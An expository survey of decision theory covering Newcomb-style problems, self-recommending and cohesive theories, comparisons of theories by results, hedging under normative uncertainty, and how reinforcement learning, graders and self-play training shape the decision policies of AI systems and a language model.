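Suppose a causal theorist can take a pill now that fixes how she will choose. If the prediction comes later, the pill influences it, so she calculates the same expected values as an evidential theorist, $990,000 for a disposition to take one box and $11,000 for a disposition to take both. If the prediction came earlier, the pill cannot change what is in the box, and a disposition to take both is worth $1,000 more. So causal decision theory recommends a disposition to take one box if she takes the pill before the prediction, and a disposition to take both if she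 takes it afterwards.

An agent that modifies itself on Tuesday would therefore take both boxes from a predictor who studied it on Monday and only the opaque box from one who studies it on Wednesday. When the successor chooses, it may be unable to tell whether the prediction came before or after the change. Let *m* be the chance that it came after. A disposition to take one box gains $979,000 if the prediction came after the change and loses $1,000 if it came before, so the causal theorist should adopt that disposition if *m* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

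Timing also matters in the predictor coordination problem. Before the forecast, fixing A is worth 9, fixing B is worth 7, and leaving the choice to a coin toss is worth 6. Causal theory therefore requires the agent to fix A, even if it would permit B afterwards. Once the forecast exists, both options are ratifiable, as before, so the ability to choose a successor does not settle the original problem.

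Pettigrew and colleagues do not count the pill against causal decision theory, because taking it causes the agent to face a better problem later. A theory can recommend improving the problems an agent will face even if it gives good advice about them. An agent that prepares for Wednesday's predictor by becoming a one-boxer improves its problem in this way. Pettigrew and colleagues think a theory should recommend its own way of choosing at least when adopting a strategy neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems arise or what the options are worth.

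### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses a broader test taken from Skyrms. A theory is self-recommending for a given set of beliefs and desires if its followers behave in one of the ways the theory ranks highest by those beliefs and desires. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget evidence, change their desires or depart from the theory, since a good theory need not recommend leaving future choices to them. Evidential decision theory still fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because its followers take both boxes even though the theory, in advance, ranks a policy of leaving the $1,000 much higher.

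Causal theory can fail even when nobody predicts anything. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she will lose her place in Eden, and that loss has utility −10.

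Eve believes that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. A single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so accepting it always makes her better off. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Stopping after 100 pieces would have given her almost 1, and causal theory ranks that strategy far above what its followers actually do.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reply that Eve's trouble comes from being unable to bind herself to a future course of action. If she could, standard decision theory would allow her to commit to a finite number of pieces. Meacham states the general idea as the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Agents can bind themselves, in this sense, if they have an extra option that leads directly to the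 outcome of a plan. Willpower would not help Eve while she follows the theory, because the theory still requires her to accept each offer.

The principle would also excuse causal theory in a case that Reed Richter published in 1986. In it, the man from *Death in Damascus* is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall. Each step towards one city makes him think that Death is more likely to be waiting there, so he turns back towards the other. He wanders in the desert for about four hours, tired and thirsty, until he must hurry to the nearer city before dark or be eaten by jackals. If he could commit himself to one city, he would go straight there.

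Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Good advice in that problem does not excuse bad advice when she can't bind herself. He likens this defence to defending causal theory in Damascus by saying that the man would do better with a randomising device that Death couldn't predict. It is plausible that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But this more modest principle doesn't protect causal theory, because some rules avoid these results without binding.

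Meacham's example is *cohesive decision theory*, which ranks complete strategies by their expected utility on the agent's initial beliefs and desires. The agent should then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. It needs no earlier commitment or special willpower to do so. Eve can stop after some finite number of pieces, but no number is best, since one more piece would always add a little. Meacham therefore permits any strategy whose expected utility is close enough to the upper limit, which leaves the exact number open.

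That shows Eve's disaster is avoidable, but not that cohesive theory is correct. Act theorists will object to it as they do to other plan theories, because its evidential version requires an agent who sees two full boxes to leave the $1,000. Like those theories, it also needs a starting set of beliefs. Meacham considers the agent's very first beliefs an arbitrary choice and prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence.

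Suppose the predictor made her forecast before the agent existed. However early the agent binds itself, it cannot influence the forecast, so an agent that follows causal theory will bind itself to taking both boxes and will usually get only $1,000. Anyone who thinks this is a bad result cannot excuse it by saying that the agent was unable to bind itself.

### What passing the test is worth

Pettigrew and colleagues note that a theory that permits every option in every problem passes the test. It permits every picking strategy, and in that respect it does better than E-admissibility, which forbids some of the strategies that fit it. But the fully permissive theory would also allow someone to choose £1 over £100. Passing the test is therefore no sign that a theory is correct, and how many of its own strategies a theory permits does not measure how good it is.

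Theories can also pass for reasons that their supporters would not welcome. Pettigrew considers a rule that takes the midpoint of an agent's range of probabilities and maximises expected utility with it. The rule recommends itself because it is a form of expected utility theory. But an agent that follows it behaves as if it had precise probabilities, which removes much of the reason for giving it imprecise ones. A theory can also pass simply because the agent is certain which problem it will face. The theory then ranks highest the strategy of doing what it recommends in that problem.

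The test is more useful for eliminating theories, and for narrowing the agent's options under a surviving theory, than for choosing a single plan. Before the offer arrives, E-admissibility gives someone who accepts it a reason not to toss a coin over Elga's bets, but no reason to follow the committee member with *h* = 0.3 rather than the one with *h* = 0.7. Each member's own strategy ranks first by that member's probabilities, so consulting the committee again only reproduces the original disagreement.

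## Comparing theories by results, and hedging between them

A decision theory can recommend its own way of choosing and still leave its followers with little of what they want, so many philosophers compare theories by their results. The comparison depends on what else changes when someone switches theories, and it gives no single figure for a theory whose followers may act in different ways. Someone unsure which theory is correct can hedge by giving some weight to each, but this is also difficult when a theory leaves the choice open.

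### The argument from riches

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) spells out the argument behind the taunt. One-boxing foreseeably has the higher average return. A correct theory would not recommend an option that foreseeably gives an agent less of what it wants than another option would. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, so by this argument it is not correct.

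Causal theorists usually reply that the two groups had different opportunities. Someone whose opaque box was empty could not have left with more than $1,000, while someone whose opaque box was full could have left with $1,001,000. On this view, taking only the opaque box is irrational even though the predictor rewards it.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, answers that the predictor pays people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and does not reward irrationality as such. A predictor who paid people for being irrational would create a different problem. A causal theorist may still think that one-boxing is irrational, but Greene argues that the theorist should then accept that rational people end up worse off here.

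Greene compares decision theorists to scientists testing a drug. An experimenter changes one thing, holds fixed whatever it does not affect, and observes the results. If she varies the act in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box stay the same and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the theory that an agent follows before the predictor examines it, the forecast changes too, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Causal theorists and their critics can agree about the outcome of both experiments but disagree about which one measures rationality.

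Varying the theory does not favour evidential decision theory overall. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, evidential theorists usually get only $1,000. In the smoking lesion case, changing an agent's theory does not affect the lesion, so a theory that forbids smoking does not protect anyone. The most successful theory across these cases would leave the $1,000 behind in both versions of Newcomb's problem and permit smoking. Functional decision theory does both, and Greene considers it a promising candidate.

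Greene also restricts which experiments count. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate, and nobody may reward or punish them for holding a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who followed causal theory, their deaths would be no more relevant than the results of a drug trial in which someone poisoned the patients who received the drug. Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent existed, because adopting a theory could not influence them. The argument from riches therefore does not support one-boxing when the prediction was made that early, although some functional theorists would recommend one-boxing there too.

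Greene's case is persuasive if the aim is to find a good theory to adopt. But a causal theorist who wants a criterion for judging acts can accept all of his results and deny that they are relevant to her question.

### A buyer who expects to lose

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a case in which a causal theorist makes a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice, with 75% accuracy, and has put $3 in each box she did not expect the buyer to take.

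The buyer can take at most one box, so at least one of them contains $3. She must therefore think that one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her, so under causal theory she should pay $1 for it. But whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller expected this and left it empty. The purchase returns 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, a loss of $0.25. An evidential theorist foresees this loss and buys neither box.

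A causal theorist can repeat that the seller treats people differently. Someone who declines has probably turned down two full boxes, and would have done better to buy one. This reply is less comfortable here than in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer can avoid the loss by declining, and she knows the average result before she pays.

The result also depends on which causal theory the buyer follows. None of her options is ratifiable, because if she settles on one box, the other is at least 75% likely to be full, and if she settles on declining, both are. A theory that permits only ratifiable options therefore permits nothing here, so we cannot say whether its followers lose money. If a buyer ends her deliberation torn between the boxes and breaks the tie by tossing a coin that the seller cannot foresee, the box she buys is full at least half the time and she gains at least $0.50 on average.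 To profit, the seller must be able to predict how the buyer picks, as the case stipulates.

### Changing one person's theory or everyone's

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes an exact measure of success. Suppose a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow the same theory *d*, perhaps through education. Sjölander scores the theory by

E(U(d)),

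the expected utility of a randomly chosen member of the population if everyone followed *d*. The measure concerns theories rather than acts, as in Greene's preferred experiment, but it changes everyone's theory at once.

Sjölander ranks three theories, assuming that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to calculate and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, causal theory scores at least as well as evidential theory, and a new theory, *personal decision theory*, scores at least as well as any other. Causal theory, as Sjölander defines it, selects the act that would be best on average if everyone in the population performed it, while personal decision theory selects the act that would be best for the particular agent.

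For example, suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. The better option is worth 1 to each person and the worse option is worth 0. If everyone follows causal theory, everyone smokes and the average value is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person chooses the option that is better for them and the average is 1.

This advantage comes largely from a difference in information. Under the first assumption, agents who follow personal decision theory know exactly how much utility each act would give them, while followers of causal theory know only the population's averages. Most causal theorists would tell an agent to use everything it knows about itself, and with the same information their advice would match personal decision theory's. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that causal theorists have been using the wrong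 rule.

In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander's second assumption can fail, because the predictor may detect signs of the agent's theory. Suppose that theories recommending the same act always lead to the same forecasts. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker promotes causal rather than evidential theory. Causal theory then scores higher only if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

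If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, promoting a theory does not change her forecasts, so Δ is 0 and causal theory scores $1,000 more. If she is 99% accurate whatever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and evidential theory scores $979,000 more. The measure therefore can't rank the two theories in Newcomb's problem until someone specifies how the predictor works.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) specifies this in detail and defends causal theory. One of his examples is an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. The predictor estimates the share of a population that would take one box, and fills every opaque box if that share is above half. Suppose the participants know that the share is either 80% or 20%, but not which. A participant who thinks these equally likely, and considers herself typical, will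 take her own choice as evidence of what the majority does. One-boxing then has an evidential value of $800,000, and two-boxing $201,000.

But within any one population, all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal concludes that the argument from riches does not work here. One-boxers expect to be rich only because they expect to be in a population of mostly one-boxers.

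An evidential theorist could reply by pooling two populations of equal size, one with 80% one-boxers and the other with 20%. Across both, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, because most of the one-boxers are in the population where the boxes are full. A policy-maker who could convert a whole population from two-boxing to one-boxing before the predictor made an estimate would raise everyone's payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. All three calculations are correct, so anyone who appeals to results has to specify whether they are comparing neighbours, pooling populations or changing everyone's theory.

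The comparison between neighbours can also count against functional theory. A functional theorist who believes that most of the population runs her decision procedure will take one box, because she supposes that the majority's choice varies with hers. She will still leave with $1,000 less than any two-boxer in her population. Anyone who uses this comparison to reject evidential theory should be prepared to use it against functional theory.

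Neal extends his argument to predictors who forecast a person's choice from broad categories such as education or background. He expects such a predictor to be much better than chance but far from perfect. Something in the person's past then influences both the forecast and the choice, much as the lesion influences both cancer and smoking. A smoker who develops cancer can say that she had the lesion through no fault of her own, and Neal thinks a two-boxer with an empty box can say something similar. He acknowledges that this rests on intuitive judgements, which an evidential theorist may not share.

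For near-perfect accuracy, Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000, and if she is simulated, it puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Giving each possibility a probability of 1/2, and assuming that a simulation would care about the real person, a causal theorist values one-boxing at

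1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing. If Neal is right, causal theorists would get rich in the very cases that make the argument from riches most compelling.

### A losing problem for every theory

Even an agreed method of comparison would not identify a theory that does best in every problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct a losing problem for any theory X. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out what X permits in this problem, then left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it and put $2,000 in it otherwise. The agent knows all this.

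| X permits | Opaque box contains | A follower of X gets | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, a theory that reverses X's recommendation does better by $1,000. In the third, a theory that requires the transparent box guarantees the best result, and X does not. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which excludes a theory that permits only ratifiable options.

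The problem is fair in that it does not punish anyone for holding a theory. The boxes have the same contents whoever faces them, so a causal theorist who meets the problem designed for functional theory can take the $2,000. X's defenders also cannot claim that other people had better opportunities. Setting up the boxes requires working out what X permits, but not predicting what the agent will do.

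Skalse considers a more promising reply, which is that followers of different theories face different problems because their beliefs differ. A follower of X who imagines taking the opaque box must suppose that X permits this, and hence that the box is empty. Someone who follows another theory can be sure the box is full and take it. But this reply would also undermine comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A causal and an evidential theorist who know their own theories can predict their own choices, so they have different beliefs about the opaque box. If that means they face different problems, then one of them usually ending up richer doesn't show that her theory handles the same problem better.

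A defender of X might also say that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it permitted the other box. This is plausible, but it would be odd to say that followers of another theory are wrong to take the $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory one follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the problems are different after all.

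The construction shows that each theory does worse than some rival in at least one problem, but one theory could still do best on average over the problems an agent is likely to meet. For example, a one-boxing theory beats a two-boxing rival by $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and might lose to it by $1,000 in the problem designed against the one-boxing theory. The rival would do better over these two problems only if the designed problem arose more than 979 times as often as Newcomb's problem. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair experiment. Ranking theories by results therefore requires a probability for each problem, as comparing picking strategies did.

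### Scoring a theory that permits several options

A theory that permits taking either of Skalse's boxes has no single result, since one follower may leave with $1,000 and another with nothing. A causal theory that permits every ratifiable option also has no single result in the predictor coordination problem. The table compares evidential theory with several ways of following this causal theory.

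| Way of choosing | Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | A | 9 |
| Ratifiable option worth most if chosen | A | 9 |
| Ratifiable option with the larger margin | B | 7 |
| Ratifiable option picked by an unforeseeable coin toss | A or B | 6 |

Evidential theory beats causal theory here under two of these three picking rules, but not under the other. The difference between 9 and 7 comes entirely from the picking rule, not from the requirement of ratifiability.

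One could try to score the permissive theory by averaging over its followers. If a share *s* of them always settle on A and the rest always settle on B, the average is

9s + 7(1 − s) = 7 + 2s.

But the theory does not determine *s*, so Sjölander's policy-maker would have to find out how people pick before she could tell what promoting the theory would achieve. Requiring people to have correct beliefs does not help her, because a group who all expect to choose A and a group who all expect to choose B can both be right about the predictor and choose rationally given their own beliefs.

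Under a more cautious method, one theory does at least as well as another only if its worst permitted result is at least as good as the other's best. Evidential theory then does at least as well as the permissive theory in this problem. But the permissive theory does not do at least as well as itself, because its worst result is 6 and its best is 9. The method therefore does not rank theories, though it can rule out some claims of superiority.

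Results can still help an agent choose a picking rule. Greene draws on Thomas Schelling's experiments from 1960, in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. If both follow a theory that has them pick at random, they win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that players need some rule to do better than chance, and that the best rule they can find is rational whatever its justification. By this standard, an agent facing the predictor should always settle on A.

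The conclusion does not carry over to the two-player version of the problem, where the best picking rule depends on what the other players choose. A rule's score in one population is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in another.

### Hedging between theories

Someone who is unsure which theory is correct may not need to wait for the dispute to end. Robert Nozick suggested giving weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, and MacAskill develops the idea as a response to uncertainty. The agent gives each theory *T* a credence C(T) and ranks an act *a* by

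H(a) = Σ C(T) · V(a | T), summed over the theories *T*,

where V(a | T) is the value that theory *T* assigns to the act.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.05 in evidential theory and 0.95 in causal theory, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing is worth 0.05 × $990,000 + 0.95 × $500,000 = $524,500. Two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $11,000 + 0.95 × $501,000 = $476,500. The agent should take one box, although it is almost sure that the correct theory recommends taking both. Much more is at stake if evidential theory is correct, so one-boxing has the higher value whenever the agent's credence in evidential theory is above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

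This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is equally valuable. MacAskill himself would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of a million. For him, the stakes therefore favour one-boxing by about 99 to 1, and a 2% credence in evidential theory would be enough to justify it.

MacAskill argues that hedging also explains why people's intuitions vary with the payoffs. If the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum, he finds it clearly wrong to take the gum. If the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box may hold an identical wish plus some gum, he finds it clearly wrong to leave the transparent box. In both cases, evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box and causal theory recommends taking both, but the choice matters more under evidential theory in the first case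 and under causal theory in the second.

An agent that faces both pairs of boxes and hedges makes a choice that neither theory recommends. Evidential theory recommends leaving both transparent boxes, and causal theory recommends taking both. The hedging agent leaves the gum and takes the wish, because this avoids risking a million lives for a stick of gum under either theory.

The explanation also weakens the intuitive case for evidential theory. Suppose one-boxing pays $20 or nothing and two-boxing pays $30 or $10, with a near-perfect predictor. Under each theory, about $10 is at stake. MacAskill, who used to call himself a committed one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to take one box here. If his reaction is typical, the appeal of one-boxing in the original problem is evidence that people give evidential theory some credence, not that they think it is probably correct.

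The *evidentialist's wager* applies hedging to an altruist who believes that many similar agents elsewhere face similar choices. Suppose there are 1,000 such agents, including the altruist, and each faces the $20 and $30 problem. The altruist cares equally about everyone's money and is sure that they will all choose alike. If evidential theory is correct, one-boxing is good news about all of them, so the stakes rise from $10 to $10,000. The stakes remain $10 if causal theory is correct, because the altruist affects only one set of boxes. Hedging therefore favours one-boxing at any credence in evidential theory above 1/1,001.

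The wager is stronger when more agents' choices are correlated with the altruist's. An altruist who cares only about people nearby has much less reason to accept it. The wager fails if the altruist expects as many agents to make the opposite choice as the same one, because the good and bad news would cancel out.

The dispute between evidential and causal theory also arises again when an agent hedges between them. MacAskill describes Sophie, who has a credence of 0.51 in evidential theory and is almost certain that both boxes in front of her contain a wish. The wish in the opaque box would save 2 million lives, and the one in the transparent box would save 1 million. Evidential theory values one-boxing at 2 million lives and two-boxing at 1 million, while causal theory values one-boxing at 2 million and two-boxing at 3 million. Sophie also thinks that she is typical and that what typical people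 do in such problems is evidence about which theory is correct, so if she takes both boxes, her credence in evidential theory will fall to 0.4.

If Sophie hedges causally, she uses her present credences, so two-boxing is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives, slightly less than the 2 million from one-boxing. If she hedges evidentially, she uses the credences she would have after acting, so two-boxing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million. She therefore takes both boxes, even though she can foresee that this will probably save only 1 million people. MacAskill uses the case to reverse the argument from riches, because the person who reasons evidentially about theories does worse here.

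### Hedging when a theory provides only a set

The formula for hedging needs a value for every option from every theory. A theory that only classes A and B as permitted provides no number to multiply by the credence in that theory. MacAskill's main framework assumes that each theory gives a complete ranking, and he uses an analogy with voting for theories that rank options without measuring the distances between them. A permissive theory provides even less, because it may leave two options unranked without making them tied.

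Suppose an agent in the predictor coordination problem has a credence of 0.4 in evidential theory and 0.6 in the permissive causal theory. It could substitute several things for the missing values:

| Substitute for the missing values | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option's value if chosen: A 9, B 7 | 9 | 7 | A |
| Each option's margin if chosen: A 2, B 6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | B |
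| Average over beliefs after settling on A and on B: A 5, B 7 | 6.6 | 7 | B |
| Approval: count each theory's credence for every option it permits | 1 | 0.6 | A |

The first two substitutes are themselves picking rules. The third depends on giving equal weight to the beliefs that go with each choice. The agent would choose A if it gave the beliefs that go with A a weight above 7/12 instead of 1/2. All three methods need something that the permissive theory omits by design.

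Approval looks more neutral because it uses only what each theory permits, but it ignores the stakes. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in causal theory would risk a million lives for a stick of gum, which is the result that hedging was supposed to prevent. Approval also treats all permitted options as equally good, so the permissive theory has no influence on the choice between A and B, and any credence in evidential theory, however small, decides it.

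The agent could instead keep the gap and check how much it affects the hedge. Suppose that, on the permissive theory, A is worth between 1 and 9, depending on which option the agent settles on, and B is worth 7. If the agent's credence in that theory is *c*, the total for A lies between 9 − 8*c* and 9. A wins throughout this range if *c* is below 1/4. If *c* is higher, the hedge permits both options, as the permissive theory does. MacAskill discusses the general difficulty under the name "infectious incomparability", but in this case a small credence in the permissive theory still leaves A as the only permitted option.

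A theory that permits no option is harder to include. The agent could leave it out and divide its credence among the others, but the theory would then have no influence on the problems where it implies that every choice is mistaken.

Even theories that provide numbers may not measure the same thing. MacAskill thinks causal and evidential theory are fairly easy to compare, because they assign the same values whenever an act is evidence only for what it causes. Those cases give the two theories a common scale. A theory that ranks options by their margins does not agree with evidential theory in this way, since a margin is a difference between two options' values. Multiplying all its margins by ten would leave its recommendations the same but make its influence on the hedge ten times as great.

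One remedy is to rescale every theory so that its values are equally spread out. If the agent does this separately for each problem with two options, the gap in value between the options is the same size under every theory that ranks one above the other. The agent then chooses the option ranked higher by theories with more total credence, which is again the wrong choice in the gum case. If the agent instead equalises the spread over many problems, the gap under a single theory can be larger in some problems than in others. The scale then depends on which problems the agent includes and how much weight it gives each.

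## What training does when theory leaves the choice open

Developers who are unsure which decision theory is correct usually choose training data, rewards and graders (the people or programs that assign the rewards) rather than build a formula for hedging into an AI system. The resulting system has a *decision policy*, which is the way it actually chooses, whether or not it follows any theory. When a theory permits several options, the system still picks one, so its training has supplied the picking rule.

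### Learning what each action pays

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to high rewards. The usual mathematics assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) lets them also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action. For example, a self-driving car that drives carefully prevents accidents on any given day, but once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it. Its journeys then take longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

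A predictor who reads the agent's policy has a similar effect. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *x*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *x*. One-boxing therefore yields 10*x* on average and two-boxing yields 10*x* + 5.

The learners that Bell and colleagues study keep a running estimate of each action's reward. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate and try the others less and less often. If such a learner settled on one-boxing, its occasional trials of two-boxing would yield 15 rather than 10, and it would start to two-box. Two-boxing is stable because the opaque box is then empty, so one-boxing yields nothing.

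Bell and colleagues prove a general result about learners whose estimates become accurate whenever their policy settles, and that end up taking only the actions they estimate to be best. Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given the policy itself. That may not be the policy that earns the most. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, but the learner ends up two-boxing. It reaches the causal theorist's answer without any beliefs about causes, because it compares actions while its policy, and so the forecast, stays nearly the same.

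This result depends on how the developer handles exploration. A learner that stops trying other actions can settle on any single action, including one-boxing, because it no longer gathers the evidence that would change its choice. The result also depends on the type of predictor. If she forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, one-boxing pays more on average whenever the agent tries it, and an ordinary learner will one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early experiment in which standard learners chose the actions with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who reads the policy is more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without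 knowing how a pseudo-random draw will come out.

Learners do not always settle on a policy. A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards change continuously with the policy, but in *Death in Damascus* the only one is to choose each city half the time. A learner that gives nearly all its probability to the action with the highest estimated reward can't do this, so it never settles. A *softmax* learner gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates, so it can learn a mixed policy. In simulations of an asymmetric version of the problem, softmax learners reliably learned the right mixture, choosing Aleppo two thirds of the time and Damascus one third, if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

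Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions and a single ratifiable policy, in which learning drives even a softmax agent away from that policy whenever it gets close. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, in which a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Learners that always favoured their highest estimate cycled through the actions, taking longer each time. If a developer stops training during such a cycle, the system keeps whatever policy it had at that moment.

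### Where the learner starts

Some problems have several ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game that has the same payoffs as the park game and an opponent that uses the learner's policy. The learner could settle on either action or on a mixture of the two, and their theorem does not determine which.

The predictor coordination problem has the same structure if the predictor reads the agent's policy. Let *x* be the probability that the agent chooses A. Then A is worth 1 + 8*x* and B is worth 7, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation, where *x* was the agent's credence.

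A learner that chooses the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time can settle on either one. If A has the higher estimate at first, its average reward is 8.6, and the learner stays with it. If B has the higher estimate, the learner's trials of A yield an average reward of only 1.4, so further exploration reinforces its choice of B. The learner has made no error, since A does yield low rewards for an agent that rarely chooses it. Two systems with the same rewards and the same learning rule can therefore make different choices, as two populations can on the evolutive account of equilibrium.

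A learner can avoid this by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a learner ends up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers. In this problem, the learner would always choose A for a while, then always choose B, and then keep the policy of choosing A because it earned 9 rather than 7.

Even a learner that values whole policies may get stuck if it improves its policy only in small steps. A policy with probability *x* of choosing A is worth

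x(1 + 8x) + 7(1 − x) = 8x² − 6x + 7,

which is lowest when *x* is 3/8. The table compares the possibilities.

| What the learner compares | What the predictor forecasts from | Where learning ends |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | The act itself | A |
| Single actions, in small steps | The policy | A if *x* starts above 3/4, B if below |
| Whole policies, in small steps | The policy | A if *x* starts above 3/8, B if below |
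| "Always A" and "always B" | The policy | A |

A learner that starts by choosing A half the time ends up choosing B in the second row and A in the third. For a language model, the starting point comes from the text it was first trained on and from later fine-tuning, so the choice of data may determine which option the model learns when the rewards allow more than one.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers could train a system to predict expected reward from the policy itself, though they do not know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) favours a different kind of learner and argues that causal and evidential theories both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

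### What the grader sees

So far the reward has been the payoff itself. In practice a grader may have to estimate how good an action was, and it can do so causally or evidentially. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that chooses whatever it expects a grader to score highest. The agent can also reason either way, and whether its reasoning or the grader's determines its choice depends on what the grader observes.

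Suppose the grader sees only whether the agent chose A or B in the predictor coordination problem. An evidential grader awards 9 for A and 7 for B. A causal grader who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely awards 5 for A and 7 for B. Because the agent's choice directly causes its score, causal and evidential agents agree about which choice will score higher. The grader's theory therefore determines what both agents choose, which is A for the evidential grader and B for the causal one.

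If the grader sees the payment before scoring, she awards 10, 0 or 7 regardless of which decision theory she holds, so the agent's theory determines its choice. An evidential agent expects 9 from A and chooses it. A causal agent's choice still depends on the probability it assigns to the predictor having forecast A.

If a causal grader sees only that the agent chose A, she concludes that the predictor probably forecast A and that 9 is the best estimate of what the agent earned. But if she awards 9, the agent will learn to choose as an evidential theorist would. To teach the agent the choice she considers rational, she has to award 5, which she knows is probably less than the agent earned.

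Grading is even harder when the grader's theory simply permits both A and B, because the theory gives her no numbers to award. She could give both options the same score, but then an agent that chose by tossing a coin would score as well as one that always chose A, even though it can expect only 6. If she scores each option by what it is worth when chosen, she has adopted a picking rule and passed it on to the agent.

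Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the grader's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have her assign scores before she observes any outcome. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she looks at both the action and the outcome, developers may need to align both her theory and the agent's. Oesterheld considers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he assumes the grader knows everything the agent knows. He does not establish which theory describes a system that is still learning. Bell and colleagues partly answer that question for rewards based on actual payoffs. They find that when the predictor reads the policy, a learner that credits single actions ends up making the choices that causal decision theory recommends, while one that compares whole policies ends up making those that evidential decision theory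 recommends.

### Training a language model against its copies

In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tested whether this kind of training also changes a language model's statements about decision theory. The experiment trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

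For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. If *k* of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator's grade is (2*k* − 17)/15 and a defector's is 2*k*/15, so a defector always scores 17/15 more. The group's average grade is *k*/16, which rises with every additional cooperator. But the training method subtracts this average from each grade before deciding which responses to reinforce, so only the comparison within the group remains, and that favours defection. The method adjusts the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating action values, so Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it, but it also pushes the model towards defection.

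The effect spread beyond the training problems. When asked which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal theory. On 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 switched the other way.

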